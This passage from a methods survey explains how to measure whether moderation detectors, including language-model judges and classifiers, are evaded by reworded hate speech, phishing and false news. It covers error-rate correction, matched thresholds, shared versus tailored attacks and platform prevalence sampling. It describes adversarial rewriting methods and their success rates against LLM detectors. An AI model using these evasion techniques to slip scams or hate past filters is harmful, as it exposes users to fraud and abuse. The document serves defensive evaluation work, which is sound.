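In the example, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 both give 50%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. The evaluator estimates those rates by having people label a sample of the judge's decisions.

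Each detector needs its own labelled sample. If the evaluator pooled the two samples in the example, the judge would seem to have a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23% on both. The corrected rates would be 62% and 38%, widening a false gap of 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data on two models answering biology questions. One judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 38 points on one model's answers but by only 9 on the other's. Using a shared correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

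The correction also becomes unstable as the TPR and FPR get closer, because it divides by their difference. In the human check of EvoHarmBench's judge, the TPR was 64% and the FPR was 54% (44 of 82). Dividing by a difference of about 0.10 turns a 1-point error in the observed rate into one of nearly 10 points in the corrected rate. These rates may not hold for the whole benchmark, but a judge this weak needs to be replaced rather than corrected for.

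*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge accepts no rewrites as valid evasions, the resulting rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked the judge independently. If people found that a judge recognises one valid evasion in five, and it accepted none of 50 rewrites, the true rate could still be as high as 29%.

### Matching the false positive rate

A detector can lower its miss rate just by flagging more of everything. Comparing detectors at their default thresholds therefore partly compares how cautious their vendors were. In this invented example, an evaluator tests two detectors on 1,000 harmless texts and 200 disguised harmful ones:

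| | Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Disguised texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, default | 0.50 | 100 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Detector B, default | 0.50 | 10 (1%) | 70 (35%) |
| Detector A, matched | 0.80 | 20 (2%) | 100 (50%) |
| Detector B, matched | 0.42 | 20 (2%) | 56 (28%) |

A seems better at the default thresholds, but it flags ten times as many harmless texts as B. To compare them at the same false positive rate, the evaluator ranks the 1,000 harmless texts by each detector's score and sets that detector's threshold so that 20 of them (2%) score above it. At these thresholds, B misses far fewer disguised texts than A. A could do better again at a false positive rate of 5%, so it is best to compare detectors at two or three rates that a platform might accept.

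Matching detectors' false positive rates is only approximate. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 harmless texts, its long-run false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so the evaluator should check the thresholds on a second harmless sample. The content of the harmless sample also matters. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores were profane or aggressive but targeted no protected group. A harmless sample without such text would make a hate speech detector's false positive rate look much too low.

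Some language-model detectors return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. To compare one of these with a detector that has a threshold, the evaluator can set that threshold so that both have the same false positive rate. Giving two models the same written policy doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates, since one may need less evidence to flag a text.

EvoHarmBench does not report false positives, which limits what it can show about the relative quality of detectors. GPT-5.5 missed fewer posts than GLM 5.1 both before and after rewriting, but we can't tell whether this reflects better understanding or a greater readiness to flag posts. Jian and colleagues themselves warn against treating EvoHarmBench as a balanced test of moderation.

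### Shared and tailored attacks

An evaluator can give every detector the same rewrites or develop a separate set against each one. A shared set allows a direct comparison, but the comparison is unfair if the rewrites were developed against one of the detectors. In the transfer test by Jian and colleagues, rewrites developed against GPT-5.5 succeeded 76.6% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 50.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes Claude look much safer. The ranking reversed with rewrites developed against Claude, which succeeded 48.7% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 72.3% against Claude. With rewrites developed against a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude were practically tied at 52.8% and 52.5%.

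A shared test set should come from people or programs that had no access to any of the detectors being compared, or contain equal numbers of attacks on each. A detector's score on this set estimates how well it handles disguises already in circulation.

Tailored sets are better for estimating how well a detector would withstand a determined attacker. They make a fair comparison only if the rewriter, starting texts, number of attempts and feedback are the same for every detector. If one detector returns scores and another returns only verdicts, the evaluator must either hide the scores to compare how well the detectors recognise harm, or leave them visible to compare the products as an attacker would encounter them.

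### Paired results and groups of similar texts

When two detectors judge the same texts, only the texts on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose both judge 500 disguised texts. A misses 150 (30%) and B misses 175 (35%):

| | B misses | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| A misses | 130 | 20 |
| A catches | 45 | 305 |

The two detectors had the same outcome on 435 texts. Of the other 65, B alone missed 45 and A alone missed 20. McNemar's test treats each of these 65 as a coin toss. If the detectors were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 3 times in 1,000. The 5-point difference has a 95% margin of error of 3.1 points for paired results, so it is probably real, provided the texts are independent. If the evaluator treated the results as two separate samples, the margin would be 5.8 points and the difference could be chance.

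Test texts are often not independent. If 20 texts use the same euphemism, a detector that recognizes it may catch all 20, while another may miss them all. Suppose the 500 texts form 25 groups of 20, and the differences between the detectors have a correlation of 0.3 within a group. Each group then carries about as much information as three independent texts, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 points to about 8, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

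A cluster bootstrap allows for this without estimating the correlation. A program draws 25 groups at random from the original 25, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the difference between the detectors. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) extends this procedure to account for the judge's errors. It resampled 82 scientific papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for the judge's error rates from the range that its labelled sample allowed. An evaluator could do the same with groups of disguised texts.

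The groups have to be truly distinct. Jian and colleagues made their 229 groups by dividing only 47 base categories, and the 42 groups of abusive posts come from three of those categories. Resampling the 42 groups would treat closely related groups as independent and make the interval for abuse too narrow. Three categories are too few to resample usefully, and adding more posts from the same three would not help.

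### Audits of commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. Two of its four public datasets consist mainly of implicit hate: ToxiGen, which is largely machine-written, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which comes from real posts. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

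| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | ToxiGen: AUC | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 0.79 | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 0.65 | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 0.67 | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 0.87 | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 | 21.8% | 55.0% |

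On ToxiGen, Perspective API missed more than twice as much hate as Google's service, but Google's service flagged over 30 times as many harmless texts. Perspective API's much higher AUC suggests that it would usually catch more hate if both services were set to the same false positive rate. But AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can't show which service is better at a particular rate. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that poor thresholds caused some of the errors, and they ask vendors for better guidance on setting them.

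OpenAI's published miss rate on ToxiGen, 33.2%, is probably a misprint. Half the texts were hateful, so that miss rate and the published false positive rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. That accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%, slightly worse than Amazon's. The figures for the other four services are consistent.

The services did better on Civil Comments, a dataset of longer and more explicit comments, where they missed between 1.8% and 28.1% of the hate. Perspective API's AUC there was 0.97, but its developer, Jigsaw, also published the dataset, so the service may have had an advantage.

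All five services flagged too much on HateXplain, a set of short explicit posts, with false positive rates of 41% to 77%. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

To find out why the services erred, two of the researchers read 1,086 of the missed texts and 928 of the harmless ones that a service had flagged. Depending on the service, they attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate and 8% to 15% to an unfamiliar name for the target group. But they considered 7% to 12% of the missed texts not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, so the published miss rates for implicit hate are probably somewhat too high. The services may also have changed since 2024, and once Jigsaw closes the Perspective API, nobody can repeat that part of the audit.

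*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. More than 107,000 comments were sent to private streams with the filter at its strictest setting. AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful comments overall, but 93% of those from ToxiGen and 94% of those from another set of implicit hate. Perspective API missed 75.4% of ToxiGen's hateful texts, and the two filters flagged similar shares of its harmless ones (about 2% for AutoMod and 1.2% for Perspective API). AutoMod therefore seems clearly weaker on implicit hate, though the two audits used different selections from ToxiGen.

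Shukla and colleagues then took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod blocked all 110. The slurs made the comments more abusive as well as easier to recognise, but AutoMod should have blocked the originals too. In another test, GPT-4o wrote harmless sentences, such as educational ones, using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, even though Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words in an empowering context. Twenty phrases is a small sample, but together the two tests are good evidence that AutoMod responds mainly to particular words.

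The newest audit, by Chance and Chang, found that the systems' agreement with community members about reclaimed slurs (Cohen's kappa) ranged only from −0.10 to 0.30. Moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. However, the systems performed different tasks. The general-purpose models classified slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, while Llama Guard 3 classified whether the text was unsafe and WildGuard whether it was a harmful request. A reclaimed slur can appear in a post that is unsafe for another reason, so the kappas don't all measure the same ability. The largest improvement in F1, ShieldGemma's rise from 0.45 to 0.64, came from the policy change that lowered its scores for both reclaimed and derogatory uses.

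Even nearly identical figures from two audits may not be comparable. Gummadi, Weber and Dash (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found that Bluesky's default moderation caught 22.2% of the harmful content in a random sample, close to AutoMod's 22%. But the Bluesky figure covers many kinds of harm in ordinary posts, while AutoMod's covers hate speech from research datasets, some of it written by people or programs to fool classifiers.

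## Measuring evasion by phishing, scams and false news

Phishing and false news may contain no trigger words to remove, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether a message is harmful. Phishing, in which a sender poses as someone trusted to obtain passwords or money, depends on a false identity and a hidden purpose, while false news depends on a false claim. For example, "Your parcel is waiting, please pay the delivery fee" is harmless when a courier sends it but a scam when a thief does.

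A valid rewrite of a false story has to make the same false claim, but a valid rewrite of a scam only has to lead the reader to the same harmful act, and it can use a different story to do so. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of phishing written by language models, divide a phishing message into a pretext, a requested action, persuasive cues such as a deadline, and a means of acting, such as a link. A judge can check a rewrite against this list. Changing the pretext from a suspended account to an unpaid invoice leaves the fraud intact, and so does dropping the deadline. A rewrite that drops the request is usually invalid, but some scams open with small talk, and the judge has to assess those as whole conversations.

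### How BODEGA scores a rewrite

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that tests how well detectors of unreliable text withstand rewriting. It has four tasks with about 400 test texts each:

| Task | Text | What counts as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | A whole article | Journalists rated its source as strongly partisan |
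| Propaganda | One sentence | It uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim |
| Rumours | A Twitter post with its replies | The post had no reliable source |

Only the fact-checking label depends on whether a claim is false. A partisan article can be accurate, and a rumour can turn out to be true. If a rewrite removes the loaded language from a propaganda sentence, the sentence may no longer be propaganda, even though its facts are unchanged.

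The score for each rewrite is a product:

BODEGA score = changed decision × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

The first term is 1 if the detector changed its decision and 0 if it didn't. The second comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely two sentences match in meaning. The third is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. An attack's overall score is the average over all the test texts. This design avoids choosing a minimum similarity below which a rewrite counts as a failure.

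One of Przybyła and colleagues' examples changes "approaching" to "coming" in a headline about radioactive dust. That takes seven edits in 67 characters, so the character similarity is about 0.90. A paraphrase with a character similarity of 0.45 would get half that score, even if readers thought it meant exactly the same. The character term is useful for respellings such as "ca||", which a reader easily recognises as "call" but a model of meaning may not. In a test of semantic evasion, however, the character term has the same defect as a limit on edit distance.

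The lowest scores also reflect low similarity in meaning. A program that paraphrases whole texts changed 82% of decisions on partisan news but scored 0.00 overall. Its character similarity was 0.02 and its meaning similarity was 0.09, so it would have scored 0.07 even without the character term. Similarities this low would be expected if the program shrank articles of about 700 words to a single sentence.

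A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a rewrite keeps the original claim. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring rewrites for each of four tasks, all from a word-swapping attack on their weakest detector. The meaning survived in 66 of the 80 (82.5%), including all 20 propaganda sentences, but changed substantially in 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts and 8 of the 20 rumours. One rewrite changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film". The date in the evidence was 1986, so the detector's new verdict was correct, but BODEGA counted the rewrite as a successful attack. Lower-scoring rewrites probably lost their meaning more often.

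The film example also started from a true claim. BODEGA's "untargeted" results count any changed decision, including a false alarm on a reliable text. Its "targeted" results are better for measuring evasion because they start only from unreliable texts that the detector had caught. Even in the targeted results, a fact-checking attack can alter the evidence as well as the claim, although someone posting a false claim usually can't change the evidence.

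### Rephrasing by language models

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, EMNLP 2025) reused the four tasks with a limit of 50 queries per text. The researchers chose this limit because outside estimates suggest that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day. A small open language model rephrased the texts. One version of the attack submitted whole rephrasings, while the other split them into small edits and tried combinations. The study compared both with an older program that swapped single words. All three attacks had access to the detector's score.

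The four detectors were a small neural network trained from scratch, the older language model BERT, and two sizes of Google's Gemma, all trained for each task. These are the results for BERT on propaganda sentences, with an added column for the score without the character term:

| Attack | Decisions changed | Meaning similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Without characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
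| Word swaps | 34.6% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Small edits | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Whole rephrasings | 56.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Without the character term, whole rephrasings move from last place to first, and they also overtake word swaps on the other three detectors. Neither ranking establishes which attack is more dangerous, because an average meaning similarity of 0.54 doesn't show how many rephrasings kept the original message.

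On the other tasks, rephrasing the whole text changed 64% of BERT's decisions about claims, 30% about news articles and 17% about rumours, while swapping words changed 31%, 0% and 5%, respectively. The word-swapping program first tests which words matter most, and this testing uses up all 50 queries on a 700-word article.

Larger detectors were not consistently safer. Rephrasing the whole text changed 55% of the larger Gemma's decisions about claims and 23% about news, both lower than for BERT, but it changed 75% of its decisions about propaganda. In the original BODEGA tests, the best attack on fact checking scored 27% higher against this Gemma model than against BERT. Robustness to word swaps is evidently a poor predictor of robustness to rephrasing.

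These percentages seem to cover the full test sets (56.25% is 234 of 416 sentences), not just the harmful texts, so none of them is an evasion rate. Only about 29% of the sentences in the propaganda data contain propaganda, so many of the "successes" may be harmless sentences that the detector began to flag.

The human check doesn't supply a valid evasion rate either, because it only compared rewrites with each other, and the better of two rewrites can still lose the original claim. Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful rewrites, with one in each pair by a language model and the other by a rival method. When they had a preference, they judged that the language model had kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Word swaps had turned "eight legs" into "six legs", for example.

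Przybyła and colleagues also note that language models often replaced crude wording with euphemisms. Their procedure filtered out most of these replacements because they differed too much from the original, so the results for small edits provide little evidence about euphemism.

### Reworded phishing emails

*Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a Washington State University poster by Liu and Stirewalt, tests a small language model trained on about 82,000 emails. The model detected 99.7% of the original phishing emails and 88.0% after another model had rewritten them as polished business messages. Liu and Stirewalt conclude that such classifiers rely heavily on telltale words instead of understanding malicious intent. The poster reports no check that the rewrites kept the fraudulent request and no test on polished legitimate mail. Detection could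 equally have fallen because the rewrites lost that request or because the classifier had learned to associate clumsy prose with phishing.

Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era*, cite earlier results in which rephrasing cut a simple word-based classifier's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points and GPT-4's by 3.2. Accuracy also counts decisions on legitimate emails, so if half the emails were legitimate and were not rephrased, the share of phishing detected fell by twice as many points.

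*CyberCane* (2026) made a better-controlled comparison and found that machine-written phishing had almost no effect on detection rates in most detectors. The detectors were trained on human-written phishing and set to flag about 1% of legitimate mail. They were then tested on phishing written by language models and, as a control, on other human-written phishing, with legitimate mail from the same source throughout. A classifier that weights individual words caught 91.7% of the machine-written phishing and 89.8% of the human-written phishing. The only method that did much worse on machine-written phishing was a rule that compared each email's words only with known phishing, not with legitimate mail. It caught 27.2%, against 44.0% in the control. Rewording therefore doesn't defeat every word-based detector, but the two sets contained different kinds of phishing, so the comparison did not test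 the same messages before and after rewriting.

Chen and colleagues tested ten existing detectors, without retraining them, on the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in three ways. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms and 0.01 when a language model rewrote more freely. SecureNet fell from 0.74 to 0.46, but the spam filter SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. MCC also depends on errors with harmless mail, but a separate test on the phishing messages alone confirmed that the rewriting method affected detection.

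Detectors with similar MCCs can also fail in opposite ways. On phishing written by a DeepSeek model, SecureNet caught 7.4% and XGBoost caught 87.8%, yet both had an MCC of about 0.20. If the test contained equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails, SecureNet flagged almost none of the harmless ones and XGBoost flagged about 72%.

Chen and colleagues compared the messages that detectors missed with those they caught. After free rewriting, the messages that SecureNet and a second leading detector missed were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention a login or account, and 31 to 39 points less likely to ask for information. In a related comparison of the same two detectors, a conversational tone made no significant difference. This suggests that the detectors relied more on explicit requests than on general style. But a message that no longer asks for anything may no longer be phishing.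 Chen and colleagues say the rewriting preserved the requested action, and this is partly supported by their finding that instructions to visit a page were about equally common in missed and detected messages. A judge would still have to check whether each missed message is phishing.

There is less evidence on other kinds of scam. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) covers fraudulent text messages, but the disguises it describes are mostly lexical, such as substituted characters. In *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025), language models reworded real phone-scam scripts while keeping the meaning consistent, and the reworded scripts evaded trained classifiers.

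### Restyled news

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that rewriting news in another outlet's style cut detectors' F1 by up to 38%. In the test sets behind that finding, a language model rewrote false articles in the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. The drop in F1 can therefore include true stories that a detector began to call false, so it does not measure how much false news escaped.

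Singh and colleagues tested three prompted language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same test sets. On one dataset, the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B fell from 86.9% to 37.1% under the most damaging combination of styles, below the 50% expected from guessing. Even this fall could consist entirely of false alarms, where true articles are labelled false, so it doesn't prove that more false news got through. With equal numbers of true and false articles, the model must have detected at least 73.8% of the false ones originally, and it could have detected up to 74.2% afterwards.

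False alarms account for much of the lost accuracy, as a comparison of the two tabloids shows. Accuracy was about 37% when the true articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and about 59% when they imitated *The Sun*, while the false articles imitated the same two news outlets in both cases. True articles make up half the test, so this 22-point gap overall means a gap of about 44 points on true articles. Unless *The Sun*'s style made true articles easier to recognise than the originals, false alarms explain at least 22 of the 50 points lost.

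Singh and colleagues also tested the models on true and false articles rewritten in a sober or sensational tone. Sober rewrites reduced accuracy only slightly, but sensational ones reduced it to between 58% and 83% of its original value. The models probably treated a sensational tone as a sign of falsehood. They also remained confident when they were wrong, so a platform that sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

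Polished prose can also make a detector more likely to flag a text. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors relied on features specific to machine-written fake news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) notes that such detectors also labelled true news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it.

### Separating style from purpose

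A detector may miss a polished scam because it had learned to treat clumsy writing as a sign of fraud, or because it failed to recognise the purpose once the wording became less explicit. Polishing legitimate messages in the same way helps to tell these apart. In this invented example, one language model polishes phishing emails and clumsily written legitimate emails under identical instructions:

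| Detector | Emails | Flagged before polishing | Flagged after polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Phishing | 95% | 75% |
| A | Legitimate | 30% | 10% |
| B | Phishing | 95% | 75% |
| B | Legitimate | 30% | 30% |

Rewriting the emails lowers the share of phishing flagged by the same amount for both detectors. The share of legitimate emails flagged by Detector A also falls by 20 points, which suggests that it was reacting to clumsy style. Detector B flags less phishing but just as many legitimate emails, so better grammar is probably not the reason. The rewriting may have obscured the phishing request or removed it, and a judge has to determine which. If rewriting raised the share of legitimate emails flagged, the detector would seem to associate polished writing with fraud.

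The test would be clearer with two more versions of each phishing email, one that corrects the grammar but leaves the request unchanged, and one that makes the request less direct but keeps the mistakes. The legitimate emails need to start out clumsily written, because a detector that already flags only 1% of them has almost no room to improve. It also helps to compare the detector's scores and not only its decisions.

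Existing studies contain parts of this design. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes pairs of phishing and legitimate emails written with the same scenario and a similar tone, so that style is a weaker clue to which is which. *Beyond Belief* (2026) does the reverse. It adds scam cues, including misspellings such as "temporarilly", to existing messages and compares language models' ratings before and after. *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) rewrites both classes under different instructions, making phishing more evasive and legitimate mail slightly more suspicious. This is a useful stress test, but it can't isolate the effect of style.

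Changing the language of the emails shows why results on legitimate messages matter. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, caught 88.9% of phishing emails in English and 100% in Bangla, but it also flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla. The detection percentages fit a sample of only nine phishing emails, so the apparent improvement is one email, while false alarms rose by about 48.

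As another control for restyled news, Singh and colleagues propose asking the models to sort the same rewritten articles by topic. If a sensational tone also made the models worse at recognising a sports story, the problem would be a general difficulty with the restyled text rather than a mistaken association between tone and false news.

### Evidence outside the text

Suppose a thief copies a bank's genuine notice and changes only the address behind the link. A detector that reads only the visible text must classify both messages the same way. If it flags 30% of such notices, it misses 70% of the fraudulent copies and wrongly flags 30% of the originals. At any threshold, the two error rates add up to 100%. Better language understanding cannot change this, so the evaluator should either leave such pairs out of a text-only test or give the detector more information.

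The sender's address can show whether a message came from the organisation it names, and the link can show where the reader would end up. Chen and colleagues also describe defences that check whether a request follows an organisation's normal procedures. Polishing the prose changes none of this evidence. Testing a classifier on the same rewritten messages with and without this evidence would show how many of the missed scams it helps catch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks some signals available to deployed filters. Those filters may therefore do better than the scores suggest.

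This evidence can also cause false alarms. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), the sender and the link had the same domain (the main part of a web address) in 98.4% of 1,000 legitimate test emails, so a rule that flagged every mismatch would have a false positive rate of only 1.6%. The rate was much higher on legitimate emails that linked to another domain, such as a company message with a link to an outside payroll or survey service. A test set should include a realistic share of such emails, as well as scams sent from hijacked accounts, where the sender's address is genuine.

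For false news, the equivalent evidence is a fact check. BODEGA's fact-checking detectors receive evidence about the claim, whereas its news detectors have only the article and must rely largely on style. Changing an article's style doesn't change whether its claims are true, so a system that compares claims with evidence should be harder to fool this way. It still has to recognise the reworded claim and find the right evidence, and a new falsehood may have no published check. The evaluator should record whether the system found relevant evidence separately from whether it judged the claim correctly, since a rewrite can cause either step to fail.

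## Estimating evasion on a live platform

A platform can count the harmful posts its detector flagged, but that count excludes posts whose disguise worked. TikTok's figures for automated removals, for example, don't show how many harmful videos stayed up. To calculate a miss rate, a platform has to look beyond its flagged posts and estimate how many harmful ones the detector missed.

### Reports, random samples and overlap

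User reports are the easiest evidence of evasion to collect, but they tend to miss codes that only sympathisers recognise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Pinterest, points out that some users don't report harmful content because they went looking for it. Across Pinterest's policies, the amount of violating content that people saw correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. A rise in reports may mean only that outsiders have learned a code.

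Random sampling doesn't depend on user reports. Reviewers read a random selection of unflagged posts, and the platform scales up their findings to estimate how many unflagged posts are harmful. This works if every unflagged post had a known chance of selection and the reviewers can recognise harm.

The overlap method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. If one method finds n₁ harmful posts, another finds n₂, and m posts appear in both sets, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. The formula assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that whether one method finds a harmful post doesn't change the chance that the other finds it.

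Disguised posts violate that assumption. Suppose a platform has 42,000 harmful posts, and 5,000 are disguised so well that neither its classifier nor its users notice them. The classifier flags 30,000 of the other 37,000. Users report 3,700, including 3,000 that the classifier also flagged. The estimate is 30,000 × 3,700 / 3,000 = 37,000, which omits all 5,000 disguised posts. The estimate can also be too high if the platform removes flagged posts before users see them, because this shrinks the overlap.

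### From 12 posts to a miss rate

Sampling unflagged posts on the same invented platform could give a better answer. The detector has correctly flagged 30,000 posts and left 10 million unflagged. Reviewers read 10,000 of the unflagged posts and find 12 harmful ones, or 0.12%, which suggests the detector missed about 12,000 in total. It therefore caught 30,000 of roughly 42,000 harmful posts, a recall of 71% and a miss rate of 29%.

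The estimate's precision depends mostly on the 12 misses found in the sample of 10,000, rather than on the sample's size. Because that count is so small, the 95% interval for total misses runs from about 6,200 to 21,000, so recall could be anywhere from 59% to 83%.

If 5 of the 12 posts were disguised, the estimate is 5,000 disguised misses, with an interval from about 1,600 to 11,700. The platform also has to know how many of its flagged posts were disguised before it can calculate a miss rate for disguised posts. If 1,000 were, recall on disguised posts would be 1,000 out of 6,000, or 17%, with an interval from 8% to 38%. Reviewing 100,000 posts instead of 10,000 would turn up about 50 disguised ones and narrow the interval for misses to roughly 3,700 to 6,600.

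### Reviewers who don't know the code

These intervals account only for sampling error. The professional moderators whom Mehta and Giunchiglia tested recognised 38% of the possible harm in children's online expressions. If reviewers spotted disguised posts at that rate, the 5 they found would imply about 13 in the sample. The platform would then have about 20,000 misses, some 13,000 of them disguised, and a recall of 60%. That number of disguised misses is above the top of the interval just calculated. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct for the disguised posts that reviewers overlook.

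Rereading is an inefficient way to find this error. About 8 disguised posts would be hidden among the 9,988 that reviewers had passed, so an expert who reread 1,000 of them would find fewer than one on average. It takes less work to slip 200 known coded posts into the queue and count how many the reviewers recognise. This will still overestimate how often reviewers recognise codes that even the evaluator doesn't know.

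Reviewers may notice that a post is coded even when they can't decode it. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, people and language models judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, defined it. F1 ranged from about 62% to 88% for detecting a dog whistle and from 30% to 74% for defining it. A label such as "seems coded, meaning unknown" would let reviewers pass suspicious posts to someone who knows the community.

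Mistakes in the other direction can distort the estimate more. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless posts violating, they will mislabel about 10 of the 10,000 sampled posts. Ten of the 12 apparent misses could then be harmless, and the detector's recall would be about 94% instead of 71%. Checking for these mistakes only requires rereading the 12 posts.

Because harmless posts far outnumber violating ones, Dobi and colleagues tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping recall acceptable. That makes sense for a policy as a whole, but the model's recall on disguised posts could easily be as low as the moderators' 38%, in which case the measured figure would be less than half the true one.

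### How platforms measure prevalence

Even a well-run sample is hard to use when violations are rare. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that a team at Facebook built to estimate how much violating content remains after automated removal. For some policies the share was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Reviewers labelled only about 1,000 posts per policy each day, so on many days they found no violations.

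If a simple random sample of 1,000 posts contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, based on the 97.5% upper limit that Torabi and colleagues use. Resampling the day's data, a common way to get an interval, fails here because every resample will also contain no violations. Torabi and colleagues instead divided posts into groups by classifier score, estimated a range for each group with a small allowance for violations not yet seen, and weighted the groups by size. For rare violations, the social network reported the upper limit to regulators.

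An upper limit allows for sampling error but not for codes that reviewers can't read. It also falls when the platform labels more posts, even if nothing on the platform has changed. Pooling 30 days of labels helps with the small counts, but it may understate a disguise that spreads within a week, because the estimate also includes the three quiet weeks before it.

Pinterest measures prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so a disguised post that a million people saw counts far more than one that few people saw. To find more violations with the same number of labels, Dobi and colleagues oversample items that are widely viewed or that the classifier scores highly, then give each item less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even when the classifier's scores are wrong.

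Oversampling high-scoring posts can still make the estimate for disguised posts less precise. Suppose all posts have equal views and a platform uses half of its 10,000 labels on the 100,000 highest-scoring posts and half on the other 9.9 million. Each harmful post found in the first group represents 20 posts, while each one found in the second represents 1,980. A well-disguised post gets a low score, so it will be in the second group. Reviewers would find only two or three disguised posts, compared with five in a plain random sample, and each would change the estimate by nearly 2,000. An evaluator measuring evasion should reserve a substantial share of the labels for low-scoring posts.

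Language-model labelling makes larger samples affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut costs more than tenfold and time about fifteenfold compared with human review. They check the model's labels against those of policy experts, but if the experts don't know a code, the check can fail to show that the model missed it.

Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year, but it keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential and publishes only relative results. Dobi and colleagues note that measurement based on what users saw is increasingly expected under regimes such as the EU's Digital Services Act. Even a published prevalence figure would combine disguised posts with plain ones that the platform hadn't removed yet, so it would not be an evasion rate. Labelling each violating item in the sample as plain or disguised would separate the two with little extra work,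 because the sample contains so few violations. Where posts are public, outsiders can also draw their own sample, as Gummadi and colleagues did on Bluesky.

### Finding coded terms that nobody has listed

Reviewers can only learn a code after someone has discovered it. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) automated part of the search for codes in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. They started with plain target words, such as the formal names of drugs, and looked for other words that would fit the same sentences.

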